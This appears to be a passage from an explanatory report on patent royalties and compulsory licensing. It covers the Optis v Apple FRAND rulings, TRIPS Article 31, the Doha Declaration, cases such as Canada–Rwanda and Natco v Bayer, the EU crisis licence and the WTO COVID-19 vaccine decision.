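The Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal that this method was unsound. One fault was that the parties and their experts could not test it at trial, because they first learned of it from the judge's draft judgment, as Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026) reports.

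The judge's main substantive error was to average every Apple licence in evidence, even five that Apple itself had not relied on, in the hope that high and low prices would cancel out. The Supreme Court answered that averaging reduces random variation but does not correct a licence that was unsuitable in the first place, in a passage that Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court’s Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026) quotes at length. Some of the licences also included an exchange of patents or a settlement of old claims, so the lump sums were not all payments for the same thing.

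Apple's licence from the chip maker Qualcomm was the worst example. Qualcomm had refused to supply 5G chips for iPhones that were about to go on sale unless Apple accepted its terms. The judge recognised that the resulting price was not FRAND and that it had an enormous effect on his average. He kept the licence in the average but replaced its price with a lower figure that the Supreme Court called "completely arbitrary".

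Apple probably paid too little for most of its other licences. It insisted on negotiating patent by patent and on calculating royalties from the smallest component that used an invention, which left out the value that the standard added to the phone. The trial judge found that neither demand was FRAND, but concluded that other patent owners had not accepted lower prices as a result. The higher courts disagreed, because he had paid too little attention to the years of expensive litigation that an owner risked by refusing a low offer from Apple.

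### The appeal figure

The Court of Appeal set a new price itself in May 2025. Lord Justice Birss, who had decided Unwired Planet as a trial judge, wrote the judgment. He set aside most of the licences and concentrated on the five he considered most reliable. These were Google's licence from Optis and Apple's licences from Ericsson, InterDigital, Nokia and Sisvel. Once unpacked, the Google licence implied a much higher royalty than any of the other four, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *Back to First Principles* (2025).

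The court considered 10, 15 and 20 cents a phone. At 20 cents, the implied stack was $52.63, more than a tenth of the $470 average price of a Google phone, which the court thought too high. It thought 10 cents too low, partly because that was so far below Google's rate. It chose 15 cents. According to Bristows' *Stop press UK Court of Appeal overturns and re-decides FRAND royalty*, this implied a stack of 6.3 per cent of the average price of an Apple phone and 8.4 per cent of a Google phone. The court applied this royalty to Apple's sales from 2013 to 2027, which produced the $502 million. Each cent was therefore worth about $33 million, and the difference between 10 and 15 cents about $167 million.

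Part of the gap between the two totals arises because the Court of Appeal charged for 15 years and the trial judge for 11. Over 15 years, the trial judge's annual fee would have come to about $77 million, which is still less than a sixth of the Court of Appeal's $502 million and very close to what Apple's $6 stack would produce. Both courts put Optis's share of the essential patents at 0.38 per cent. They disagreed mainly over how much all the essential patents together are worth.

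The Supreme Court preferred the Court of Appeal's general approach of selecting the best comparable licences and working from those. It also accepted that an appeal court may set a FRAND royalty itself if it has all the evidence it needs. But it held that the Google licence should have played no part.

That licence covered nearly the same patents, but the Supreme Court found its price unreliable as evidence of what Apple should pay. Although Google is a large company, it sells few phones. One expert estimated its sales at a fiftieth of Apple's, and another at less than a hundredth, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *苹果5.02亿美元专利费被推翻* (2026). If a worldwide patent dispute costs $20 million and would cut the royalty by 5 cents a phone, a company that sells 3 billion phones saves $150 million by fighting, while one that sells 60 million saves $3 million, which is less than the dispute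 costs. Google could therefore have had good commercial reasons to pay more than the patents were worth, though the court did not find that it signed for this reason.

The Court of Appeal also used the Google licence inconsistently. Its own check had shown that Google's rate was too high, but it then rejected 10 cents for being too far from that rate. The Supreme Court also found that the Court of Appeal was wrong to rule that a patent owner is entitled to the top of the range when several royalties would be FRAND (Claims Journal, *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis*, 2026).

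A different High Court judge will now reassess the price. The Supreme Court suggested focusing on Apple's licences from Ericsson, InterDigital and Nokia. It left open whether the right royalty is higher than any of the three implies, because Apple's delaying tactics may have lowered the royalties in all of them. Comparative Patent Remedies predicts that the result will fall between the two rejected figures.

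The new assessment avoids the Google problem but makes patent counting more important. Ericsson, InterDigital and Nokia licensed their own portfolios, so the judge has to scale their prices to Optis's much smaller one. The judge must also estimate what those companies would have charged if Apple had negotiated fairly, a figure that no contract contains. Comparable licences are useful because they come from real bargaining, but much of the bargaining in this market is affected by hold-up, which made Optis's licences too expensive, and hold-out, which made Apple's too cheap.

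US courts have also struggled to settle on a figure. In a parallel case against Apple in Texas, over five American patents, Optis was awarded $506 million in 2020 and $300 million after a retrial on damages. An appeal court vacated that judgment too, and Apple then won outright, leaving Optis with nothing (ip fray's *Apple's Texas trial win over Optis has implications for UK Supreme Court* (2026)). The English Court of Appeal had planned to treat whatever Optis finally won in Texas as a minimum for the worldwide royalty.

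### Paying for past sales

The Supreme Court also had to decide how much past use a licence fee can cover. In England, a patent owner normally has six years to sue over an infringement. In *InterDigital v Lenovo* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that this limit does not affect a FRAND licence, because a willing licensee would pay for everything it had used since its first sale. Apple argued in its written case that companies in the industry generally respect limitation periods when they negotiate.

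The Supreme Court rejected the InterDigital rule. In principle, a manufacturer need not pay for sales that were already too old for a lawsuit when negotiations began. It must still pay for sales that were recent enough at that point, however long the talks last. For example, an owner that first asks for a licence in 2026 can charge for sales in 2021, even if the parties are still arguing in 2030, but not for sales in 2015.

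This did not change the start date in Apple's case. Optis had approached Apple in early 2017, when all sales since January 2013 were less than six years old, so Apple still has to pay from January 2013. Counting back six years from the February 2019 lawsuit instead would have excluded roughly the first seven weeks of 2013.

The rule handles delay by either side fairly well. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by prolonging the talks, and an owner cannot stay silent while a product becomes popular and then demand royalties for its whole history.

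### Adequate remuneration for medicines

Compulsory licences for medicines also need a fair price. Article 31 of TRIPS requires adequate remuneration in the circumstances of each case, "taking into account the economic value ...", but gives no method for calculating it. Comparisons with other licences can mislead here too. The Supreme Court likened the trial judge's averaging in Optis to an official's mistake in setting a royalty for the ulcer drug cimetidine, because both gave weight to licences that were not truly comparable.

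Many governments have preferred to set the royalty as a simple percentage of the generic manufacturer's sales. India initially set a royalty of 6 per cent for the generic company Natco in 2012. *Remuneration Guidelines for Non-Voluntary Use of a Patent on Medical Technologies* (2005), written by the economist and campaigner James Love for the World Health Organization and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), compares several formulas. In 2001, UNDP had suggested a royalty of 4 per cent of the generic price, raised by up to 2 percentage points for a particularly innovative drug and lowered by up to 2 for one that governments had helped to develop.

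Canada uses a sliding scale for generic medicines that its manufacturers export under compulsory licence to countries unable to make their own. The royalty depends on the importing country's position in the UN's Human Development Index, which ranks countries by income, education and life expectancy:

> Royalty rate = 4% × (number of countries + 1 − importing country's rank) ÷ number of countries

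The country at the top of the index would pay the full 4 per cent, and the country at the bottom almost nothing. The exporter applies the rate to the value of the supply contract. A patent owner that thinks the result is too low can ask Canada's Federal Court for more.

Love's guidelines also describe a tiered royalty method, which starts from the price of the patented medicine in a rich country:

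> Royalty per treatment = 4% × rich-country price × (income per person in the licensing country ÷ income per person in the rich country)

Where a disease is especially common, the method replaces income per person with national income divided by the number of people who have the disease. This lowers the royalty for countries that have to treat many patients.

The two formulas can give very different results. For example, a treatment might cost $10,000 in a rich country and $200 as a generic. The importing country ranks 150th of 177 on the index, and its income per person is a twentieth of the rich country's. Canada's rate is 4 per cent × 28 ÷ 177, or 0.63 per cent of the generic price, which is $1.27 per treatment. The tiered method gives 4 per cent × $10,000 ÷ 20, or $20, which is a tenth of the generic price.

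The gap arises because the two methods start from different prices. Canada's formula takes a percentage of the generic price, which mostly reflects the cost of production, so the patent owner earns less as generic manufacturers become more efficient. The tiered method starts from the price in rich countries, which may better reflect what the treatment is worth to patients. But that price also reflects the patent owner's power to exclude competitors, which a compulsory licence is meant to overcome. Whoever drafts an AI licence would likewise have to decide which price or revenue to apply a percentage to.

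The 4 per cent is a policy choice, and the adjustment measures the buyer's means. Neither formula estimates the price that a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed. The formulas are therefore less exact in theory than a FRAND valuation, but officials can apply them in an afternoon using public figures. A similar formula would be hard to use in the mobile-phone industry, where both sides are large companies and neither has an obvious claim to a discount based on low income.

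### Courts and standing tribunals

More than seven years after Optis sued Apple, the parties still have no price. An alternative to the courts is a permanent tribunal that specialises in setting rates. Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, compared courts with such tribunals in a review for the UK Intellectual Property Office. His earlier article, *Global Rate Setting* (2019), proposed a non-governmental tribunal that would determine the total royalty for a standard and divide it among the patent owners.

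Copyright law already has bodies of this kind. In the United States, three Copyright Royalty Judges set royalty rates, including those that internet radio stations pay for recorded music, usually for five years at a time. By law, one judge must know copyright and another must know economics. The UK's Copyright Tribunal settles disputes between users of copyright works and the organisations that license them collectively.

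A standing tribunal has two large advantages over a court. First, its rates can cover many users at once. A FRAND judgment settles the price between two companies, and the next pair has to start again, often without seeing the figures, because they are redacted from the published version. The American copyright rates apply to every eligible user, including small ones that could never afford a four-week trial. Second, a tribunal can consider all the owners together. A court that values a single portfolio doesn't control what other courts award for the rest of the stack, so a royalty of 15 cents can imply a total that nobody has ever agreed to pay. A tribunal that fixed the total first would not have this problem, though owners would still fight over their shares.

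Specialist tribunals still have to use judgement. The copyright judges also rely on comparable deals, and appeal courts sometimes overturn their decisions. After one appeal, it took them until 2023 to finish setting the royalties that music-streaming services owed songwriters for 2018 to 2022. A tribunal's mistake also affects a whole industry, rather than just two companies as in Optis.

The harder problem is giving a global FRAND tribunal authority. Congress could create the copyright system because it had already decided that owners of certain rights must license them in the United States. No legislature has that power over patents worldwide, so the tribunal would depend on standards bodies and companies agreeing to use it. Even regional versions have met resistance. In 2023 the European Commission proposed that the EU's intellectual property office arrange non-binding opinions on total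 royalties and FRAND terms, but withdrew the plan in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The UK government consulted in 2025 on a more modest change, a dedicated court track for setting SEP rates. That could make individual cases quicker and cheaper, but a court would presumably still price one portfolio at a time.

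## When can a state license a patent without its owner's consent?

TRIPS lets a government license a patent for almost any reason. Its restrictions cover whether the user has to approach the owner first, the licence's scope, what the owner receives and who can review the decision. The government also needs a national law that provides for such licences. Some governments have used them to buy cheap copies of medicines, and others have got the owner to lower its price merely by preparing to issue one.

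### The conditions in Article 31

The WTO text of Article 31 requires a government to consider each authorisation "on its individual merits". The government therefore has to decide about particular patents and users, and cannot open a whole field, such as all cancer drugs, to everyone.

The would-be user must first have tried to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms and have failed within a reasonable time, which the article does not define. A government may waive this step in a national emergency or other extreme urgency, though it must then notify the owner as soon as it reasonably can. It may also waive the step for public non-commercial use, such as buying medicines for state hospitals. In that case, officials do not have to search for patents, but they must inform the owner promptly if they know, or have good grounds to know, that a valid patent covers the product.

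*TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly strong form of government use in the United States. A federal statute lets the government and its contractors use any US patent without asking or notifying the owner. The owner can claim compensation but cannot stop the use, a limit on remedies that TRIPS expressly permits. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, therefore already has this power over their American patents, at least for its own purposes.

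The licence's scope and duration must match its purpose. It must be non-exclusive, so the owner can keep selling the product and licensing others. The licensee can sell the licence only together with the business that uses it. The authorities must be able to end the licence once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to return, but they must protect the licensee's legitimate interests, for example if it has built a factory.

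The article is stricter about semiconductor patents, which a government may license only for public non-commercial use or to correct conduct that a court or agency has found anti-competitive. For example, a government could not license a patent on an AI chip to a commercial rival just because the chip was too expensive.

A licence must also be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market". Lawyers usually take this to mean more than half, so a manufacturer that makes 10 million tablets under a licence could export just under 5 million. The owner is entitled to adequate remuneration, which governments have calculated with the formulas described earlier. A court or a separate higher authority must be able to review both the licence and the payment, but the article does not require the government to suspend the licence during the review.

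A finding of anti-competitive conduct loosens these rules. The government may then skip the negotiation, take the abuse into account when setting the payment, and let the licensee export without limit. It may also refuse to end the licence if the conditions that led to it are likely to recur.

A patent owner whose invention improves on somebody else's patented invention can get a compulsory licence for the earlier one only if the improvement is an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. They must offer the earlier patent's owner a licence for the improvement in return.

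### What the Doha Declaration settled

Article 31 does not limit the reasons for granting a licence, but in the late 1990s drug companies and some governments behaved as if it did. In 1998 the South African drug manufacturers' association and a group of mostly multinational companies sued the South African government over a law meant to make medicines cheaper. Combination treatment for HIV then cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. According to *A One-Time-Only Combination* (Weber and Mills, 2010), the case mobilised campaigners and developing-country governments.

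The United States weakened its own position in the autumn of 2001 by threatening to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin after letters containing anthrax killed several people. It dropped the threat once Bayer roughly halved the drug's price.

A few weeks later, WTO ministers meeting in Doha, Qatar, adopted the Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. It says that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" members from protecting public health, and confirms that each member may decide on what grounds to grant licences and what counts as a national emergency. The Access Campaign of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) stresses that licences are therefore not limited to emergencies or to particular diseases such as AIDS. An emergency only removes the duty to negotiate with the patent owner first.

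The declaration also freed the least-developed countries from having to grant or enforce patents on medicines until 2016, which members later extended to 2033. These countries can buy generics without getting a compulsory licence or paying the patent owner. Dunn and colleagues found 46 cases of governments invoking this exemption between 2004 and 2009 and none since, perhaps because governments don't have to report using it.

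Fernández and Heinzel (2025) point out in *The Intellectual Property and Public Health Regime Complex* that the declaration left the international patent rules fundamentally unchanged, and that companies and their home governments continued to challenge licences. The declaration's value was mostly political and practical. Procurement agencies in sub-Saharan Africa had faced threats of lawsuits for supplying generic HIV drugs, and could now point to a text that every WTO member had accepted.

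### How one country can produce for another

Ministers at Doha did not solve the problem of countries without drug factories. Such a country could license imports, but the home-market rule prevented a manufacturer abroad from making a patented drug mainly for export. As IATP's *Implications of the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* explains, the importer had to find a supplier in a country where no patent was in force. That was still fairly easy in 2001, because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves. It would become harder from 2005, when India had to start granting such patents.

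On 30 August 2003, WTO members agreed to waive the home-market rule for medicines. They later made the waiver permanent through an amendment, Article 31bis, which took effect on 23 January 2017 after two-thirds of members accepted it.

The system requires action by two governments. The importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much it expects to buy. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also show that it cannot make enough of the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the country must also license the import, though a least-developed country can instead declare that it will not enforce the patent. The exporting country then grants its own manufacturer a licence for that order. The manufacturer must mark the products so that customs officers can recognise any diverted to richer markets.

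The patent owner receives one payment, in the exporting country, based on what the drug is worth to the importing country. Article 31bis also allows a developing country to re-export the licensed drug within a regional trade bloc if at least half the bloc's members are least-developed countries. The drug can go to other developing countries in the bloc that share the same health problem, which makes larger orders possible.

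### Canada and Rwanda

Canada was one of the first countries to write the 2003 decision into national law, and the only one whose manufacturers have used it. In December 2004, after talks with MSF, the Canadian generic company Apotex agreed to develop a pill combining three HIV drugs. The main dates come from Canada's October 2010 account to the WTO, as published by KEI, an American group that campaigns on patents and medicines.

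| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | Canada's cabinet adds the pill to the list of drugs that manufacturers may export |
| December 2005 to June 2006 | Canada's health department reviews and approves the pill |
| 13 July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent owners for voluntary licences covering 15.6 million tablets |
| 19 July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO that it intends to import the pill |
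| 4 September 2007 | Apotex applies for a compulsory licence |
| 19 September 2007 | Canada's Commissioner of Patents grants it |
| October 2007 | Rwanda invites bids for the contract |
| May 2008 | Apotex announces that it has won |
| September 2008 | Apotex ships 6,785,000 tablets |
| September 2009 | Apotex ships 7,628,000 tablets |

Intellectual Property Watch's *Rwanda Pioneers Use Of WTO Patent Flexibility For HIV/AIDS Medicine* (2007) reported that Rwanda had estimated it would need 260,000 packs over two years, but reserved the right to change the figure because it could not predict its needs with certainty. The authorised 15.6 million tablets would treat about 21,000 people for a year at two tablets a day. The two shipments came to 14.4 million tablets, or 92 per cent of the authorised amount.

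According to Hestermeyer's *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda* (2007), the licence covered nine patented inventions. One owner, GlaxoSmithKline, had agreed to the export in August 2007 (KFF Health News' *GSK Gives Consent to Canadian Drug Company To Manufacture Generic Antiretroviral*), but Apotex could not agree terms with all the other owners. None of them opposed the compulsory licence.

Apotex said afterwards that it would not use the system again (Intellectual Property Watch, *Last Cheaper AIDS Medicines For Rwanda Under WTO*, 2009). The Canadian government and its critics explain this differently. Canada told the WTO that the system had worked well and that the licensing steps took just over two months. It attributed the rest of the delay to the fact that no country asked for the drug for a year after its approval, and to Rwanda's eight-month tender. Countries could also get medicines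 in other ways by then.

Weber and Mills attribute much of the delay to the system itself. Several countries told MSF they did not want to name themselves as buyers because they feared pressure from drug companies and the World Bank, and no licence is possible until a buyer comes forward. Canadian law also required the manufacturer to state a maximum quantity, although buyers can rarely predict their needs. It limited the licence to two years, with an extension only to finish shipping the original amount. Apotex needed a named customer before it could apply, but the customer had to hold an open tender, which Apotex might lose.

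The manufacturer, Apotex, had little to gain either, because it offered the pill at the cost of its ingredients to match Indian prices. Apotex was privately owned, and Weber and Mills think a company with outside shareholders could hardly have justified the effort.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Canada was defending its own law, and Weber worked for a law firm whose clients included Apotex. Canada is right that the patent office acted quickly, in 15 days. But requiring a poor country to announce publicly that it will override a patent probably discourages the demand that Canada was waiting for.

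Later experience supports the critics. Dunn and colleagues found five recorded attempts to use the export system by the end of 2024, and only the one for Rwanda succeeded. In 2021 Bolivia wanted a COVID-19 vaccine from Canada, but the vaccine was not on Canada's list of exportable drugs. The South Centre noted in February 2026 that 25 WTO members had not accepted Article 31bis, and called for a review of why the system remains "practically unused".

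### Natco v Bayer

India's 2012 licence for the cancer drug sorafenib is the best-known case in which a private company, rather than a government, applied for the licence. Bayer sold the drug, which treats advanced liver and kidney cancer, as Nexavar. The generic manufacturer Natco asked Bayer for a licence in December 2010. Bayer refused, and in July 2011 Natco applied to India's Controller of Patents.

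Indian law lets anyone apply three years after the grant of a patent, on any of three grounds. In March 2012 the Controller found that Natco had established all of them:

- *Unmet need.* Bayer's sales reached only about 2 per cent of the patients who could have benefited. Another generic company, Cipla, was also selling the drug, but Bayer was suing it for infringement and so could not count Cipla's sales as its own.
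- *Price.* Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees a month, then roughly $5,500, which very few Indian patients could afford.
- *Local working.* Bayer imported the drug and did not make it in India. The Controller took "working" a patent to mean manufacturing in the country.

The licence capped Natco's price at just under 9,000 rupees a month, about $175, a cut of 97 per cent. Natco had to pay Bayer 6 per cent of its net sales, or roughly 530 rupees for each month of treatment, and give the drug free to at least 600 patients a year. The licence was to last until the patent expired.

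Bayer lost every appeal. In March 2013 the Intellectual Property Appellate Board upheld the licence and raised the royalty to 7 per cent. It relaxed the local working requirement, accepting that imports might be enough in some cases if the owner could show why it could not manufacture in India. The Bombay High Court dismissed Bayer's challenge in July 2014, and India's Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

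The dispute lasted four years from Natco's first letter, but Natco could sell the drug for most of that time. The legal result is narrower than its reputation suggests. Affordability is a ground for a licence specifically under Indian law, and the reasoning on local manufacture is open to challenge because TRIPS forbids discrimination between imported and locally made products. The Controller also enforced the duty to negotiate. In 2013 he rejected an application from BDR Pharmaceuticals for the leukaemia drug dasatinib because BDR had not seriously tried to get a licence from the owner, Bristol-Myers Squibb.

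### Bargaining in Brazil and Thailand

Brazil used the threat of a compulsory licence to get a lower drug price. In August 2001 its health minister announced that Brazil would license the HIV drug nelfinavir, and within days the seller, Roche, cut the price by 40 per cent. Brazil's threats were believable because its state laboratories already made other HIV drugs.

Brazil's talks with Merck over another HIV drug, efavirenz, failed in 2007. Merck charged $1.59 a tablet and offered a 30 per cent discount, but Brazil wanted to pay 65 cents, the price Thailand paid. That May, President Lula signed Brazil's first compulsory licence for an HIV drug, with a royalty of 1.5 per cent, and the government bought generics from India for about 45 cents. A Brazilian state laboratory did not supply its own version until 2009, so Brazil initially depended on foreign manufacturers despite having a domestic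 drug industry.

Abbott retaliated when Thailand licensed its HIV drug Kaletra without its consent. Between November 2006 and January 2007, the Thai health ministry issued licences for Kaletra, another HIV drug called efavirenz, and the heart drug clopidogrel. All three licences were for government use, so the ministry did not have to negotiate with the patent owners first. In March 2007 Abbott withdrew its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand. One was a heat-stable form of Kaletra, which mattered in Thailand's hot climate because the existing capsules needed refrigeration.

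A compulsory licence did not help Thailand with this, because it lets others copy a patented product but does not oblige the owner to bring its next product to the country. An AI developer that replaces its models every few months would have even more leverage from withholding new ones.

Abbott also made a concession in April 2007, offering Kaletra to more than 40 poorer countries for $1,000 per patient a year, less than half of what Thailand had been paying. So the Thai licence probably lowered the price for patients elsewhere, while Thai patients bore the risk of losing access to new drugs. Thailand went on to license three cancer drugs in 2008. It held back on a fourth, imatinib, after Novartis offered to supply many patients for free.

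Thailand also faced trade pressure from the United States, as did Colombia when it considered licensing imatinib in 2016. Colombia never issued that licence and instead used price controls to lower the drug's price.

### How often governments use the power

The famous disputes give a misleading picture of how licensing usually works. In *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities*, ’t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues (2018) collected licences, patent letters held by procurement agencies and other documents covering 2001 to 2016. They found 100 instances of possible compulsory licensing, compared with the 34 listed by earlier researchers. Of the 100, 52 were for government use. An instance could be a licence, a request for one or a government's announcement that it intended to issue one.

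Governments carried out the licence in 81 of the 100 cases. In six others the patent owner offered a lower price or a donation, and in five it granted a voluntary licence. The authorities rejected five applications on legal or procedural grounds. One applicant withdrew, one application had been pending since 2005, and in one case no relevant patent existed. Most of the completed licences attracted little publicity because officials issued them as part of routine HIV drug purchasing.

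Dunn and colleagues extended the search to 2024 and found 149 instances, of which governments executed 91. Patent owners' offers ended 23 of the 49 that failed. The pattern has changed considerably over time:

| | 2001–2016 | 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 113 | 36 |
| Executed | 70% | 33% |

A quarter of the later cases were still pending. Excluding them raises the recent rate to 44 per cent, still well below the earlier one. Most early licences were for HIV drugs in developing countries, but high-income countries accounted for more than half of the instances between 2015 and 2024, often for expensive cancer drugs or treatments for rare diseases.

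Compulsory licences for HIV drugs became less common partly because patent owners began to license voluntarily. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates licences that let generic companies supply many poorer countries at once. These agreements often exclude middle-income countries, which is one reason Colombia turned to a compulsory licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir. Its health ministry declared the drug a matter of public interest in October 2023, and the licence followed in April 2024.

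### The EU's licence for emergencies

European governments can grant compulsory licences under national law, but each licence covers only one country. During COVID-19, this looked inadequate for products made across several countries. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* therefore lets the European Commission grant a single licence for the whole EU. The regulation is dated 16 December 2025, was published in the Official Journal on 30 December, and took effect on 19 January 2026.

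The Commission can act only after the EU has declared an emergency under one of three existing laws, two on public health and one on disruption to the internal market. It must conclude that the EU needs the invention to supply products for the crisis, and that voluntary agreements or other means could not provide them within a reasonable time. It must also give the owner a chance to comment. The Commission then chooses a manufacturer that can start quickly, fixes the maximum quantity and sets the payment, taking into account any public money that helped develop the invention. The licence expires automatically when the emergency ends.

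The law strongly protects owners. Manufacturers cannot export products made under the crisis licence. The Commission can fine a licensee up to €300,000 for breaking the rules, but it cannot fine an owner that obstructs the process. Defence products are excluded, and so are gas and chips, according to a statement by EU governments on the provisional deal, republished by Press Club Brussels. However, the Commission must assess by the end of 2027 whether the list of emergencies needs updating, with particular attention to semiconductors for medical equipment.

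The regulation also imposes no duty to disclose trade secrets, so an AI developer could keep its model weights secret even if the Commission licensed all its patents.

A separate provision may help poorer countries. A manufacturer that wants to produce medicines in several EU states for export under the WTO system can now apply to the Commission for one licence instead of applying to each state. This removes some paperwork, but the importing country still has to identify itself and state what it needs.

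### A threat, or too slow to matter?

Many observers think compulsory licensing works mainly as a threat. The price cuts by Bayer and Roche support this view, as do the 23 cases that ended with an offer from the patent owner. The true number of such cases is probably higher, because no database can include threats that officials made in private. Fernández and Heinzel report that some people believe even Article 31bis gave poorer countries some leverage in price talks, though it has been used only once. That claim is hard to test, since a company may lower its price for other reasons, such as competition or bad publicity.

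The opposing view is that the procedure is too slow and expensive to worry a patent owner. Rwanda waited more than a year for its first tablets after notifying the WTO, and Apotex made no profit. Campaigners and patient groups have had little success with formal requests. Dunn and colleagues trace 32 instances to these groups, of which three led to a licence and eight to a discount or donation.

Both views understate how routinely governments have used this power. During the HIV epidemic, governments issued most of the licences they considered, and generic competition helped cut the price of the earliest treatments by 99 per cent. The criticism about delay is strongest for exports under Article 31bis and for contested licences sought by private companies, and much weaker for government use, which requires no prior negotiation. Since 2017, however, governments have gone through with far fewer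 of the licences they considered, so there is a stronger case now than in 2010 for seeing the power mainly as a threat.

A threat is also less effective if the owner doubts that the government can carry it out. Brazil and Thailand could point to Indian factories already making the drugs and health systems ready to buy them. A country that threatened to license an AI developer's patents would need another company able to build a comparable model from them. If no such company existed, the developer could refuse to lower its price and lose very little.

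## What did the pandemic negotiations over vaccine patents and benefit sharing achieve?

A compulsory licence usually covers one or a few patents in one country. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to go much further and suspend most international intellectual property rules for COVID-19 products. After 20 months of talks, members agreed to relax one export limit for vaccines, and no country appears to have used the relaxed rule. Governments have since tried, through the World Health Organization (WHO), to settle in advance who will get vaccines in the next pandemic. They adopted a treaty in May 2025, but it cannot take effect until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them.

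### The proposal of October 2020

India and South Africa submitted their proposal on 2 October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was on the market. Rich countries with 13 per cent of the world's population had already reserved 51 per cent of the future supply, according to Mercurio and Upreti's *From Necessity to Flexibility* (2022). The proposal would have suspended the sections of TRIPS on copyright, industrial designs, patents and trade secrets for anything that helped prevent, contain or treat the disease. Those sections make up 40 of the agreement's 73 articles, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement*.

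Under the waiver, a government that changed its own law could have let any factory make any COVID-19 product without examining each patent, paying the owner or limiting exports. The waiver would not itself have required companies to reveal how they made their vaccines. A government could have ordered them to do so without breaking TRIPS, but most of the companies with the know-how were abroad, beyond the reach of such an order.

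The waiver's sponsors argued that compulsory licensing was not designed for a crisis of this size, and that many countries lacked the laws or the officials to use it quickly. They also argued that exclusive deals between vaccine companies and manufacturers kept other capable factories idle. The European Union replied that it saw no sign that intellectual property was a real barrier. Other opponents warned that a waiver could disrupt supply chains and discourage research.

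### From the American shift to the four-party text

On 5 May 2021 the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, announced that the Biden administration supported waiving intellectual property protections for COVID-19 vaccines. The announcement revived the talks but did not endorse the proposal, which also covered tests, treatments and equipment. China changed its position too. Germany remained opposed, and the European Commission preferred to make compulsory licensing easier.

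The sponsors, by then 62 governments, issued a revised text later that month. It specified its scope as health products and technologies but still covered all of them, and Mercurio and Upreti point out that it could have stayed in force indefinitely. The EU's counterproposal of June 2021 was much more modest. Governments would recognise the pandemic as an emergency, so that manufacturers could skip negotiations with patent owners. Royalties would reflect affordable prices, and an exporting country could list all its destinations in one notification.

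The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, then brought the United States, the EU, India and South Africa together for private talks. Their text leaked on 15 March 2022. Balasubramaniam observes in *TRIPS Waiver Negotiations Go Down to the Wire* that it resembled the EU's proposal more than the original one. It did not address trade secrets, and the United States had insisted on limiting it to vaccines. None of the four governments would formally present the text to the other members, so Okonjo-Iweala took the unprecedented step of circulating it herself on 3 May.

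The last major dispute was over whether China would be eligible for the waiver. One option in the draft would have excluded developing countries that had exported more than a tenth of the world's doses in 2021, which in practice meant China. China offered not to use the waiver if it remained formally eligible. American officials at first refused, because they wanted the text to explicitly exclude a country that already had its own vaccines. The final version made all developing countries eligible and encouraged those that could already make the vaccines to opt out.

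### What each clause changed

Ministers adopted the decision on 17 June 2022. Most of its clauses restated what Article 31 of TRIPS already allowed.

| Clause | Rule for eligible countries | Difference from the existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They may authorise use of patents needed to make and supply COVID-19 vaccines without the owner's consent | None in substance |
| 2 | They may do so by any legal instrument, such as an executive order or a court order | A clarification, useful to countries without a licensing law |
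| 3(a) | The manufacturer need not ask the owner first | Very small, since governments could already skip this step in an emergency |
| 3(b) | The manufacturer may export any share of its output to other eligible countries | The main change |
| 3(c) | Importing countries must try to prevent re-export, except for humanitarian reasons in exceptional circumstances | Looser than Article 31bis |
| 3(d) | The owner's payment may reflect the humanitarian purpose of a vaccine programme | A clarification |
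| 4 | Protection of companies' trial data does not prevent rapid approval of a licensed vaccine | A clarification |
| 5 | They report a licence to the WTO after granting it | Lighter than Article 31bis, which requires notice beforehand |
| 6 | They may use the decision for five years, until 17 June 2027, unless members extend it | A new time limit |
| 7 | Other members may not bring certain unusual trade complaints against them | None at the time |
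| 8 | Members will decide within six months whether to include tests and treatments | A new deadline |
| 9 | Their other rights and duties under TRIPS stay the same | None |

Clause 3(b) lifted the home-market rule, so a licensed factory could export its whole output without naming a buyer or stating a quantity, the requirements that had caused so much trouble for Apotex and Rwanda. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* (2022), a same-day commentary written from the perspective of access-to-medicines campaigners, called this the decision's "tiny bright light".

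The rule on which countries could use the decision weakened it. Eligible countries that could already make COVID-19 vaccines, such as India, were encouraged to give up their right to use it. Medicines Law & Policy objected that the countries with factories were the ones most likely to make the decision work. Mercurio and Upreti, who generally preferred the decision to a broad waiver, also found it hard to see how this limit would help in a pandemic. Rich countries could neither export nor import under the decision, as Love (2023) stressed in his comments to the TRIPS Council. Manufacturers therefore had fewer potential customers to help cover the cost of a factory.

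Clause 7 may matter more now than it did in 2022. It protects countries using the decision from "non-violation" complaints, in which one government says that another has broken no rule but has still deprived it of a benefit it expected from the agreement. WTO members had suspended such complaints under TRIPS since 1995, but their ministerial conference in Yaoundé ended in March 2026 without renewing the suspension. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that the complaints remain unavailable because members have never agreed on their scope. If that is wrong, a country that licensed a cancer drug could face such a complaint, while one that licensed a COVID-19 vaccine under the decision would be protected.

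### Tests and treatments

Members missed the December 2022 deadline for deciding on an extension to tests and treatments, and kept talking for another year. The sponsors said poor countries still could not get enough of either. Opponents doubted that there was a shortage or that patents had caused it. According to the WTO's *TRIPS Council Draft Report Waiver*, 65 members put the extension to the General Council in December 2023, but the Council did not agree on it.

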